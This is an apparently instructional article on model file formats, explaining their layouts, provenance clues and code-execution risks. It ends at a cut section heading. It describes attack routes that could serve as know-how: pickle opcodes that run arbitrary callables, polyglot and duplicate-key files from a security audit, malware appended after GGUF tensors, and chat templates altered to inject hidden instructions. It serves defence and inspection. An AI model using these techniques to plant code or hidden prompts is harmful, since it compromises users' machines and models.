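# What machine learning model files reveal about their origin, and how loading them can run code

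## What a saved model file contains

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set automatically during training. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the program's outputs fit the training examples. The developer then saves the numbers to disk, and people share the model by exchanging the resulting file or files. Most sharing happens through model hubs, which are public websites where anyone can upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing one model's descent from another.

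### Weights and architecture

The learned numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. They are grouped into tensors, which are arrays of numbers that each have a name, a number type and a shape. A plain list has one dimension, a table has two, and some tensors have more. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation. It combines its input with its own tensors and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has dozens of near-identical layers and billions of weights.

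PyTorch is the library in which most developers build models, and its guide to saving them, *Serialization semantics* (2026), includes a network small enough to write out in full. The first layer turns four input numbers into two, using a tensor named `l0.weight` with two rows and four columns and a tensor named `l0.bias` with two numbers. The second layer turns those two numbers into one, using `l1.weight` (one row, two columns) and `l1.bias` (a single number). That makes thirteen weights. For an input $x$ the network computes

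$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x + b_0), \qquad y = W_1h + b_1$$

where ReLU is an operation that replaces every negative number with zero. The saved file holds the four tensors. ReLU has no numbers of its own, so it leaves no trace there.

ReLU affects the network's output. With the weights printed in the guide and the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the first layer produces −0.4106 and 0.0715. ReLU changes the negative value to zero, and the network returns about −0.087. A program that loaded the same thirteen numbers but skipped ReLU would return about −0.355, with no error message.

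The operations and their order are the model's architecture. Hugging Face's *How do Transformers work?*, a chapter of its course on language models, distinguishes the architecture from the checkpoint, a saved set of weights that fits it. BERT is an architecture, and `bert-base-cased` is a checkpoint that a Google team trained for it. People call either one "the BERT model", which often causes confusion about what somebody has released. Usually, program code defines the architecture and a file stores the checkpoint. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, one code file defines the operations and another holds attributes such as the number of layers. Those two files are enough to build a model that runs, but its weights are random, so its output is meaningless.

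Checkpoints also hold some numbers that are not learned in the usual sense. PyTorch's guide gives the example of a normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through it. The layer's saved state includes a running mean, a running variance and a counter named `num_batches_tracked`. The counter goes up as the layer processes batches of training data, so the file keeps a small record of the training run. Some checkpoints also include the state of the run itself, so that training can resume.

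### Why a loader needs names, shapes and number types

Serialisation turns the objects in a program's memory into bytes that a disk can store, and deserialisation turns the bytes back into objects. A tensor's bytes are stored in one continuous run, with nothing to mark where each number or row ends. Sixteen bytes could be four 32-bit numbers or eight 16-bit numbers, and eight numbers could form two rows of four or four rows of two. The bytes fit all of these readings, but only one gives back the original tensor.

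File size alone doesn't determine the number of weights in a full-scale model either. Hugging Face's *Loading models* shows the index of a checkpoint with a total size of 28,966,928,384 bytes. The checkpoint holds 7.24 billion weights if each takes four bytes, or 14.48 billion if each takes two.

The loader uses each tensor's name to match it to a slot in the model. According to Hugging Face, the loader first creates the model with random weights, then reads the saved weights and puts them in place. A tensor named `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` goes to the slot with that name in the first layer (numbering starts at zero). If no slot has that name, or the tensor's shape is wrong, the loader can't place its numbers.

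This is also why shared files keep so much descriptive information. An uploader could hide a model's design by renaming the tensors, but would also have to supply a modified loading program, which few people would bother to run.

### A repository on a hub

A repository is a folder with a version history. According to Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, the smallest useful one contains the weights and `config.json`, and a model card is recommended as a third file. Repositories for language models hold more. Hugging Face's file list for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a language model of about seven billion weights from the French company Mistral AI, includes two weight files in the safetensors format and an index that maps each tensor name to one of the two. It also includes a second complete copy of the weights in PyTorch's pickle format, again as two files and an index. The remaining files are small.

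`config.json` is the most informative of the small files. Hugging Face's documentation calls it the model's blueprint. It records the number of layers, the vocabulary size, and the number and dimensions of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate each word to the others. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and converts them to numbers, because the network can only work with numbers. `tokenizer.json` holds the vocabulary that maps tokens to numbers, and `tokenizer_config.json` records special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, and the longest input the model accepts. `generation_config.json` holds default settings for producing text.

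Models made for conversation also need a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model reads. In Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, which records the upload of one such model, the template is a separate 54-line file. The model card, `README.md`, gives human readers a description of the model and its licence. It can also name the earlier model from which this one came, but that field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it.

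The files differ greatly in size. In osanseviero's *Mistral-7B-v0.1*, a duplicate of the Mistral repository, `config.json` is 571 bytes and the first weight file is 9.94 gigabytes.

In a repository like this one, the weight files contain little besides the tensors and their names, number types and shapes. The layer settings, vocabulary, licence and stated parent model are in separate files in the same folder. A weight file copied out of the folder therefore loses most of its description, and the uploader can rewrite that description, or replace it with another model's, without changing the weights.

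People can keep track of a weight file by its hash, a short value that a program computes from all of the file's bytes. The hash changes if any byte changes, so two people whose copies have the same hash can treat them as the same file, even if the file names differ. Different hashes don't always mean different weights, because the same weights saved in two formats have different hashes.

### Three kinds of format

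Some formats hold only data. Safetensors is the simplest of them. Its header, written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, lists the tensors, and the raw numbers follow. *Safetensors*, the project's page at the PyTorch Foundation, states that a file has no executable content and that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, also holds only data, but more kinds of it. Its specification, from the ggml project, requires the file to contain everything needed to load the model, so it includes the layer settings, the vocabulary and often the chat template. The weights are usually compressed by using fewer bits for each number. Bin Adil and Aamir used a compressed GGUF copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 that took up 4.4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 15 for an uncompressed model with the same number of weights.

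Neither format stores the operations. A GGUF file names its architecture in a short text field, such as `llama`, and the program that opens the file must already have code for that architecture. The specification mentions storing a description of the operations only as a possible future extension.

A file in pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. The loader carries them out in order, and some of them make it run a named callable (a Python function or class). PyTorch's ordinary save command uses pickle. Since version 1.6, it has produced a zip archive with the instructions in `data.pkl` and the raw numbers in a folder beside it.

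The callables in a harmless file do routine work. Hugging Face lists the callables it detects in each pickle file. It found three in the first weight file of pminervini's *mistral-7B-v0.1*, a pickle copy of the same Mistral model, including one that rebuilds a tensor and one that creates an ordered dictionary. But pickle puts almost no limit on which callables a file can reference, and a file that references a harmful one loads in the same way.

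PyTorch files can also hold numbers that none of their tensors use, because the library saves the whole block of memory behind a tensor. In an example from its guide, saving a five-number slice of a 999-number array stores all 999 numbers in the file.

The remaining formats store the computation together with the weights. ONNX is a format for moving models between libraries. SavedModel is a format from Google's TensorFlow library, and Keras, a library for building networks layer by layer, has its own file formats. TorchScript lets PyTorch models run outside Python. ONNX and SavedModel files contain a computation graph, which describes the operations in order, while a TorchScript archive contains readable source code. If the developer of the thirteen-weight network had exported it to ONNX, the file would include the ReLU step.

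It is less clear how much harm these formats allow. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of safer pickle loading, lists pickle, TorchScript and HDF5 (the container format behind older Keras files) among the formats that permit executable content during loading. For ONNX and SavedModel, it notes operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but no observed attacks.

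| Format | What the file stores | Can loading run code from the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors with names, number types and shapes; optional text fields | No |
| GGUF | Tensors, layer settings, tokenizer, often a chat template | No, though chat software may later run the template |
| PyTorch pickle (`.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin`) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, plus raw numbers | Yes, unless the loader restricts the callables |
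| TorchScript | Weights and the model's code | Yes |
| Keras in HDF5 | Weights and a description of the layers | Yes, in some files |
| ONNX | Weights and a computation graph | Only in specific settings |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a computation graph | Only in specific settings |

The table classifies individual files, but a repository can contain more than one type. For example, a folder whose weights are all in safetensors may also contain Python code for an unusual architecture. Transformers runs that code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

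### How the formats came about

Pickle became the standard for sharing models largely because it already came with Python and could save nearly any object, and because PyTorch adopted it. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about untrusted pickle files back to 2011, but few researchers worried while they mainly exchanged files with people they knew. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face calls the risk acceptable for a young field but unacceptable once sharing among strangers became routine.

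Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Later that year, PyTorch 1.13 added a restricted loader that lets a pickle file use only callables on an approved list. Version 2.6 made this loader the default.

GGUF followed in August 2023, and Wolfram's *GGUF (.gguf)* credits the programmer Georgi Gerganov with its release. The earlier formats GGML, GGMF and GGJT stored a model's settings as a bare list of values, with no field for the architecture, so a program could not identify the kind of model it had opened. Adding a new setting also made existing files unreadable. GGUF fixed these problems by giving every setting a name and a type. As a by-product, some of its fields now help a reader work out where a file came from.

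In the spring of 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. By then it was the default format on Hugging Face, and its maintainers were working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle model. That figure overstates the exposure, since many of these repositories, like Mistral's, also contain a safetensors copy, which Transformers loads when it finds both. Pickle-only repositories, the better measure, had more than 400 million monthly downloads and included 29 of the 100 most popular repositories.

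Someone who has just downloaded a model file therefore needs to know what it can do to the computer that opens it, as well as what can be learned from it about its origin, such as the design the weights fit, the tools that wrote them, and the earlier model they started from. The order in which these questions are answered hardly matters for a safetensors file. With a pickle file, the safety question has to come first, because the usual way to look inside is to load the file, and loading runs the instructions it contains.

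## How safetensors and GGUF files are laid out

A reader can inspect a safetensors or GGUF file without running anything from it. Many GGUF files contain a small program, the chat template, but it is stored as ordinary text and runs only when software prepares a conversation for the model. Both formats put a description of the tensors at the front, followed by the tensors' raw bytes. The description is tiny next to the data but contains nearly all of the readable information.

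### A safetensors file, byte by byte

According to the format description on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, the first eight bytes of a safetensors file are a whole number, N, that gives the length of the header. This number is stored in little-endian order, with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are the header, which is JSON text that must begin with `{` and may end with spaces as padding. The rest of the file is tensor data.

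For each tensor, the header gives a name and three fields. `dtype` is the number type, such as `F32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers. `shape` lists the dimensions. `data_offsets` gives the positions where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counted from the start of the data, not the start of the file. The end position is one past the tensor's last byte, so subtracting the beginning position from it gives the tensor's size in bytes.

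Take a file with one tensor, `w`, that has two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Six numbers of four bytes each take 24 bytes, so the header is:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This text has 57 characters of one byte each, and the whole file is 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes long.

| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bytes 0–7 | The number 57 |
| Bytes 8–64 | The header text |
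| Bytes 65–88 | Six numbers, first row first |

A writer might add seven spaces to the header so that the data starts at a multiple of eight. The file would then be 96 bytes long and have a different hash, although it would hold the same weights.

The header can contain one entry that doesn't describe a tensor, named `__metadata__`, which holds only pairs of text strings. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* uses a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as its example. The entry in that file has a single pair, `"format": "pt"`, which marks the tensors as PyTorch ones. Some training tools write far more there. Anyone can edit or delete the entry without changing the model's weights.

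### What the loader checks

A header can incorrectly describe the bytes that follow it, either accidentally or deliberately, so the safetensors library checks the header against those bytes before returning any tensors.

A safetensors file starts with an eight-byte number that gives the header's length. That number can be as large as 18 quintillion, so a program that accepted any value might try to reserve more memory than the computer has. The safetensors library rejects any header above 100 MB, which Hugging Face describes as a hard limit.

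The library then checks the tensors in the order of their data. Each must start where the previous one ended. This rules out overlaps, which would allow a small file to list the same bytes under thousands of names and fill the computer's memory on loading. It also rules out gaps, where somebody could store data that belongs to no tensor. Each tensor's byte count must also match its shape and number type (in the example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24). Otherwise the program could read too few bytes, or some of the next tensor's.

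The last tensor must end at the last byte of the file. If the file is too short, the download probably broke off, and the library reports the problem immediately instead of failing later when it tries to read the missing numbers. The library also rejects a file with extra bytes after the last tensor, even if all the tensors are intact. Hugging Face added this check in 2023, after auditors showed how an attacker could use the extra bytes.

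### The 2023 security audit

Hugging Face ordered the audit together with Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models. A team from the security firm Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks reading the safetensors source code, running automated analysis tools on it, and writing tests that saved random tensors, loaded them again and compared the results. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, none of them high severity. The team rated three medium, three low and three informational, and left one unrated.

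One medium-severity finding was that the library did not check for extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second file there to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program would load a harmless safetensors model, while another would open the same file as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built polyglots with four other formats and delivered them inside the audit report, which was both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

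Another medium-severity finding was that the library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking that the result fitted in 64 bits. A shape of $2^{32}$ by $2^{32}$ has $2^{64}$ elements, one more than the largest 64-bit whole number, so the result wraps around to zero. The library would have accepted a tensor of this shape with no data, and a program could have crashed when it tried to use the tensor. In a language with weaker protections than Rust, the same mistake can have more serious effects, such as exposing or overwriting other parts of memory.

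The remaining medium-severity finding was that few of the library's own tests used malformed files, although the tests ran more than 87% of its lines of code.

The JSON standard doesn't specify what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejects a header with duplicate names, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. An attacker could therefore write a file that loads one set of tensors in one program and a different set in another. Hugging Face responded to this low-severity finding by improving the documentation, but a third-party loader may still accept duplicates.

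In April 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues reviewed the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For the tenth, Hugging Face had banned tensors with no elements, but it withdrew the ban because PyTorch produces them. For three of the nine resolved findings, Hugging Face added documentation or a warning rather than changing the code to rule the problem out.

One of those three was the script that converts pickle files to safetensors. It loaded the pickle without restrictions, so a malicious file could run code during the conversion. Hugging Face then added a warning and a confirmation step. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair summary for loading safetensors files, but someone who converts an untrusted pickle on their own computer still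 risks running malicious code.

A two-person-week review of one version of one library can't rule out other flaws, and its result doesn't extend to other programs that read the format. A better reason for confidence is that a loader has little to do. Kellas and colleagues tie a format's security to the range of operations it can express, and safetensors needs very few because it encodes only weight values.

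The auditors also recommended a format signature, a version number and, in the long term, a binary header in place of JSON, but safetensors still has none of these.

### The parts of a GGUF file

A GGUF file begins with four magic bytes, fixed values that identify the format and spell `GGUF` in text. The next four bytes hold the version number. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' registry of file formats, uses these opening bytes as the format's signature, so software can recognise a GGUF file even if someone has renamed it. The opening bytes also distinguish GGUF from safetensors. If a safetensors loader read the first eight bytes of a version 3 GGUF file as a header length, it would get about 14 billion bytes, far above the 100 MB limit for safetensors headers.

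According to the ggml specification, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries come next. Each metadata entry has a key, a code for the type of its value, and the value. The value can be a whole number, a floating-point number, true or false, a text string or an array. A string's length comes before its text. After the metadata, a tensor table gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset, and the tensor data comes last.

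Every tensor must start at a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value. The program that writes the file fills any gaps between tensors with zeros. This alignment lets a program map the file into memory and use the tensors without copying them first.

The same six-number tensor makes a larger file in GGUF, even with just one metadata entry:

| Part | Bytes |
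|---|---|
| Magic bytes | 4 |
| Version (3) | 4 |
| Number of tensors (1) | 8 |
| Number of metadata entries (1) | 8 |
| Entry setting `general.architecture` to `llama` | 45 |
| Tensor table entry for `w` | 41 |
| Zeros up to the next multiple of 32 | 18 |
| Tensor data | 24 |
| Total | 152 |

No program could run this file as a model. The specification requires seven more entries for the `llama` architecture alone, including the number of layers and the number of attention heads.

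### Which GGUF keys matter

The specification standardises dozens of keys and allows communities to add their own. These bear most on a model's origin and behaviour:

| Keys | What they record |
|---|---|
| `general.architecture` | The design that the loading program must support |
| `general.name`, `general.author`, `general.organization`, `general.license` | The model's stated identity and terms of use |
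| `general.basename`, `general.finetune`, `general.size_label` | The base model, the aim of later training, and the size class |
| `general.quantized_by`, `general.file_type` | Who compressed the weights, and the number type of most tensors |
| `general.source.*` | The model from which somebody converted this file |
| `general.base_model.*` | The number of parent models, with a name, author, version and web address for each |
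| `general.datasets` | The stated training data |
| `llama.block_count`, `llama.embedding_length`, `llama.context_length` and similar | Layer settings, with the architecture's name as a prefix |
| `tokenizer.ggml.*` | The vocabulary, the rules for building tokens, and the special tokens |
| `tokenizer.chat_template` | The program that arranges a conversation into text for the model |

Some of these keys are better evidence than others. The loading program relies on the layer settings, so a false one tends to cause trouble. If `llama.block_count` is too high, for instance, the program looks for layers that aren't in the file. The fields for the author, parent models and training data don't affect how the model runs, so whoever writes the file can put any text in them or leave them out.

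Two GGUF files with identical tensors can behave quite differently, because the tokenizer keys and the chat template also affect behaviour directly. If somebody changes the ID of the end-of-text token, the model may stop too early or keep going. A changed template can add instructions that the user never sees, and attackers have already exploited this.

### How number type and shape determine stored size

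For ordinary number types, a tensor's size is its number of elements times the bytes per element. Most GGUF files hold quantised weights, which means that each weight is rounded to one of a small number of levels so that it takes fewer bits. As Bin Adil and Aamir explain, each of GGUF's quantised types packs a fixed number of weights into a block with a fixed number of bytes. The size is then

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{number of weights}}{\text{weights per block}} \times \text{bytes per block}$$

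In the type `Q4_0`, a block holds 32 weights in 18 bytes. Sixteen of the bytes hold a four-bit number $q$, from 0 to 15, for each weight. The other two hold a scale $d$ that the whole block shares. The program recovers each weight approximately as

$$w \approx d\,(q - 8)$$

One of the larger tensors in a Mistral-7B layer, `mlp.down_proj.weight`, has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58,720,256 weights. At 16 bits per weight, it takes 117.4 million bytes. In `Q4_0`, it takes 1,835,008 blocks of 18 bytes, or 33.0 million bytes. This averages 4.5 bits per weight because the blocks also store scales.

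A quantised file usually mixes several types, since some tensors tolerate rounding better than others. The compressed Mistral copy that Bin Adil and Aamir used is a 4.4-gigabyte `Q4_K_M` file, which works out to nearly five bits per weight. `general.file_type` gives only the type that most of the tensors use, so a reader has to check the tensor table for the exact mixture.

Safetensors doesn't yet have block types like these. A quantised safetensors model typically stores the packed numbers and the scales as separate tensors, and the shapes in its header can differ from those of the original weights. Hugging Face added formal support for block-quantised formats to the library's roadmap in April 2026.

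### Bytes after the last tensor

A tensor's size follows from its type and shape, so a reader can calculate where a GGUF file's data should end by adding the start of the data section to the end of the last tensor within that section. Few programs check that the file ends there. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, common runtimes (programs that run models) such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the header points to. Anything after the last tensor doesn't change how the model loads or behaves, and the runtimes don't warn about it.

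The safetensors library would refuse to load the 89-byte file if someone added a megabyte to it. A megabyte added to the end of a GGUF file would go unnoticed, and Düzgün found malware there in two models on Hugging Face.

A reader can detect bytes appended to a file by comparing the calculated end of its data with the actual file size. At the usual alignment, a difference of fewer than 32 bytes may be padding added by the software that wrote the file, but a larger one needs an explanation. A hash helps only if it comes from a copy made before someone added the bytes. If the original uploader added them, the published hash covers them too.

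### Reading the header of a remote file

A web server can send part of a file when a program asks for a range of byte positions. This is an HTTP range request, and it makes the header of a very large model available in seconds. For safetensors, Hugging Face describes a method with two requests:

1. Ask for bytes 0 to 7 and read the header length, N.
2. Ask for bytes 8 to 7 + N and read the JSON.

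The GPT-2 file in the example holds 137,022,720 weights of four bytes each, or about 548 megabytes. The header lists every tensor in the file but takes up only kilobytes. Its entry for `h.10.ln_1.weight` has the type `F32`, the shape [768] and the offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. These are 3,072 bytes apart, which matches 768 numbers of four bytes each. A third request, for the 3,072 bytes starting at position 8 + N + 223,154,176, would fetch only that tensor.

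Hugging Face uses the same method to display information about safetensors models on its website. The method also works for models too large for most people to store. BLOOM, an open language model from the BigScience research project, has 176 billion 16-bit weights and takes up about 350 gigabytes, but a reader can count its weights from the headers.

GGUF takes a little more work because the file doesn't include the total length of its metadata. A program has to read the entries in order and fetch more bytes as it needs them. pkg.go.dev's *GGUF Parser* does this in chunks and uses the result to estimate how much memory a model will need. A program must also fetch more data than for safetensors, because the vocabulary comes before the tensor table. With 32,000 tokens, the text lengths, scores and type codes alone take 512,000 bytes, which is still about a hundredth of one percent of a 4.4-gigabyte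 file.

A server's reply to a range request normally includes the size of the whole file, so the check for extra bytes doesn't require a full download either. The header can't show whether the weights are any good or whether they are the ones the name suggests, because even a file of random numbers can have a valid header.

### Models split across several files

Developers often split a large model into parts, called shards, to keep each file manageable. Every safetensors shard is a complete file with its own length field and header, and its offsets start from zero. To see all of a model's headers, a reader fetches the index, usually `model.safetensors.index.json`, and then makes two range requests per shard. A two-shard model such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 therefore takes five requests.

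The index is a separate text file that someone can edit without changing the weights. If the index and a shard's header disagree about which tensors the shard holds, the header is better evidence, because the safetensors library checks the header against the data. A shard is still readable without the index, but it describes only its part of the model.

The GGUF specification puts a shard's position in the file name. One of its examples, `Grok-100B-v1.0-Q4_0-00003-of-00009.gguf`, is the third of nine parts. The rest of the name gives the base model, size, version and number type. ggml warns that existing file names vary too much for programs to rely on this pattern. For example, if the version is missing, a program can easily mistake the number type for the name of a fine-tune, a model trained further for a particular purpose.

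### Versions and governance in 2026

The current version of GGUF is 3, according to the specification that the Linux distribution Debian packaged in March 2026. Version 2 widened most counts from 32 to 64 bits to allow for larger models, and version 3 added support for computers that store the most significant byte first. The version number changes only when the file structure does. Adding new metadata keys doesn't change it, so two version 3 files can contain very different sets of keys.

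The safetensors library has version numbers, but the file format doesn't. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists 0.8.0 as a stable release, and a test release of 0.9.0 followed on 24 September 2026. According to the download tracker pepy.tech, 0.8.0 accounted for 62.5% of the library's downloads over the latest quarter and 0.7.0 for 28.9%. The format has no field for the library version, so a file doesn't normally show which release wrote it.

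When safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, its trademark, code repository and governance passed to the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's two core maintainers remain on the technical steering committee and still run the project day to day. The file format did not change, and existing files load as before.

Hugging Face, which started safetensors, gave up formal control of that format within weeks of GGUF's developers joining the company. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, reported on 20 February that the company of Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, was becoming part of Hugging Face.

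## How a pickle file rebuilds a model by running instructions

A pickle file stores the tensors' names, shapes and number types among the instructions that rebuild the model, rather than in a table at the front. Comments in `pickletools`, a Python module for inspecting pickles, describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, which is software that carries out its own small set of instructions.

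### The stack, the memo and the opcodes

Each instruction starts with a one-byte code called an opcode, sometimes followed by a value. The pickle machine keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile, and most instructions either put an object on top or take objects off the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that a later instruction may need again. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so it runs each instruction once until it reaches `STOP`, then returns the object on top of the stack. The loader ignores any bytes after `STOP`, according to *pickle*, Kerr and Warsaw's documentation for Python's pickle module.

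Pickling the pair of numbers (1, 2) produces an 18-byte file, which Real Python's *pickletools* lists instruction by instruction. `PROTO` gives the format version, 5, and `FRAME` gives the number of bytes that follow. Two `BININT1` instructions put 1 and then 2 on the stack. `TUPLE2` replaces them with a pair, `MEMOIZE` saves the pair in the memo, and `STOP` returns it.

Pickle has similar opcodes for text, lists and dictionaries. It has none for a tensor or a network layer, so for those it relies on Python code that is already on the loading computer. These opcodes connect the file to that code:

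| Opcode | What the loader does |
|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Reads a module name and a callable's name from the file, imports the callable and puts it on the stack |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Does the same with two names that it takes off the stack |
| `REDUCE` | Takes a callable and its arguments off the stack, calls it, and puts the result on the stack |
| `NEWOBJ` | Takes a class and its arguments off the stack and creates a bare object of that class |
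| `BUILD` | Takes saved attributes off the stack and gives them to the object below |
| `BINPERSID` | Takes an ID off the stack and replaces it with an object from outside the pickle |
| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top object |

### What Python writes for an object

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a small example with a class named `Data`, whose objects have one attribute, `important_stuff`. Saving an object with the value "42" produces a 62-byte file. Without the instructions that write to the memo, it contains:

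```
PROTO 4
FRAME 51
'__main__'  'Data'        put two names on the stack
STACK_GLOBAL              import the class Data
EMPTY_TUPLE               no arguments
NEWOBJ                    create a bare Data object
EMPTY_DICT                start a dictionary of attributes
'important_stuff'  '42'   put an attribute's name and value on the stack
SETITEM                   add them to the dictionary
BUILD                     give the object its attributes
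STOP
```

The file does not contain the class's source code. Python gives the module name `__main__` to the script a person runs directly, so the author defined `Data` in that script rather than in an installed library.

A class can replace this default with a method named `__reduce__`. Python calls the method when saving an object, and the method returns a callable and its arguments. It can also return up to four more items, such as attributes to restore or entries to add to a dictionary. Python then writes instructions to import the callable and build the arguments, followed by `REDUCE`. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up library whose tensor class returns a weight-reading function and the name of a weight file. Loading the pickle calls the function with that file name and puts the result in the tensor's place.

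`__reduce__` runs only when the object is saved. The file contains what the method returned, so the class that defined the method doesn't have to exist on the loading computer. The loader doesn't check that the callable produces the kind of object the author saved.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A modern PyTorch checkpoint is an uncompressed zip archive, so ordinary archive software can list its contents without running the pickle. PyTorch documents four kinds of record:

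| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | The pickle instructions |
| `byteorder` | The word "little" or "big", for the order of the bytes within each number |
| `data/0`, `data/1` and so on | Raw numbers, with a separate file for each block of memory |
| `version` | A version number that the loader can use |

PyTorch added the `byteorder` record in version 2.1, so a zip archive without one probably came from a release between 1.6 and 2.0, unless another tool wrote or repacked it.

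Developers usually save a state dictionary, which maps tensor names to tensors. Suppose that it has a single entry, the two-by-three tensor `w` from the safetensors example. The listing below gives the instructions in `data.pkl`, leaving out all but one of the writes to the memo:

```
PROTO 2
GLOBAL 'collections OrderedDict'           import the ordered dictionary
BINPUT 0                                   copy it to memo slot 0
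EMPTY_TUPLE                                no arguments
REDUCE                                     create an empty dictionary
BINUNICODE 'w'                             the tensor's name
GLOBAL 'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'   import the rebuilding function
MARK                                       its arguments start here
MARK                                       an ID starts here
BINUNICODE 'storage'
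GLOBAL 'torch FloatStorage'                32-bit floating-point numbers
BINUNICODE '0'                             the numbers are in data/0
BINUNICODE 'cpu'                           the device that held them
BININT1 6                                  there are six of them
TUPLE                                      the ID ends here
BINPERSID                                  get the numbers
BININT1 0                                  start at the first one
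BININT1 2, BININT1 3, TUPLE2               the shape, (2, 3)
BININT1 3, BININT1 1, TUPLE2               the step sizes, (3, 1)
NEWFALSE                                   a training setting, switched off
BINGET 0, EMPTY_TUPLE, REDUCE              a second, empty dictionary
TUPLE                                      the arguments end here
REDUCE                                     rebuild the tensor
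SETITEM                                    store it under 'w'
STOP
```

The six numbers are stored outside the pickle, as 24 bytes in `data/0`. `BINPERSID` passes an ID to PyTorch's loader, which reads the bytes from that file. Following the step sizes, PyTorch moves three numbers forward for the next row and one for the next column. If two tensors share a block of memory, both IDs lead to the same numbered file, which shows that the model uses the same numbers in two places. The ID also gives the device that held the numbers when they were saved, usually `cuda:0` for a computer's first Nvidia graphics processor.

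A state dictionary from a PyTorch module (a layer or a whole network) also has a short record of layer versions attached, so `BUILD` appears just before `STOP`.

Even this harmless file imports three callables and uses `REDUCE` three times, so `REDUCE` alone doesn't indicate an attack. The checkpoint in Hugging Face's *Pyke/1*, a small language model, imports the same callables, except that `torch.HalfStorage`, for 16-bit numbers, replaces `torch.FloatStorage`.

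### What the references reveal

A file that contains more than a state dictionary can give away much more. The library flair, for processing text, produced ner-english-fast, a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in English sentences. Hugging Face's *flair/ner-english-fast* lists 21 references in the model's first upload, a 257-megabyte file. They include:

| Reference | What a reader can infer |
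|---|---|
| `flair.models.language_model.LanguageModel` | The file came from flair and includes one of its language models |
| `gensim.models.keyedvectors.Word2VecKeyedVectors` | The model also uses word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, from the library gensim |
| `flair.embeddings.token.StackedEmbeddings` | It combines several representations of each word |
| `torch.nn.modules.rnn.LSTM` | It has recurrent layers, which process text one step at a time |
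| `torch.nn.modules.dropout.Dropout` | It has layers that randomly drop values during training |
| `numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct` | Some of the data is in NumPy arrays, and an older NumPy release wrote it |

Someone who knows when a library moved or renamed its code can use the names in a pickle file to narrow down the version that saved it. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, renamed `numpy.core` to `numpy._core` in version 2.0, so the reference in the last row helps to date the file. Flair's module names changed too. In an early upload of ner-english, a related model, Hugging Face found `flair.embeddings.StackedEmbeddings`, without the `token` part. The same file refers to `torch.nn.backends.thnn`, an internal part of early PyTorch releases.

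References can also show how a model was trained. In another flair file, Hugging Face detected `torch.optim.sgd.SGD`, a standard method for adjusting weights, and `flair.training_utils.AnnealOnPlateau`, which makes the adjustments smaller when progress stalls. The uploader evidently saved some of the training state with the model. A reference to `torch.torch_version.TorchVersion` suggests that the file also contains a PyTorch version number.

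Some names suggest the wrong Python version. That file also refers to `__builtin__.set` and `__builtin__.long`, which are Python 2 names, but every PyTorch release with a `TorchVersion` class requires Python 3. Kerr and Warsaw explain that when Python 3 writes a pickle in a protocol (format version) below 3, it converts module names to their Python 2 equivalents by default. The `__builtin__` prefix is therefore evidence only of an old protocol.

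The protocol number is also only a weak clue to the Python version. Python's default protocol was 3 in versions 3.0 to 3.7 and 4 in versions 3.8 to 3.13, and it has been 5 since version 3.14. But a program can choose another protocol, and PyTorch 1.12 sets its own default to 2. That's why the one-tensor file uses `GLOBAL` and not the newer `STACK_GLOBAL`.

References are fairly reliable evidence, like the layer settings in a GGUF file, because a false one would normally make loading fail. However, they describe the software that last saved the model, which may not be the software that trained it. Anyone who can load a model can save it again with newer tools and lose the older names.

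### Saving a whole model, and why it breaks

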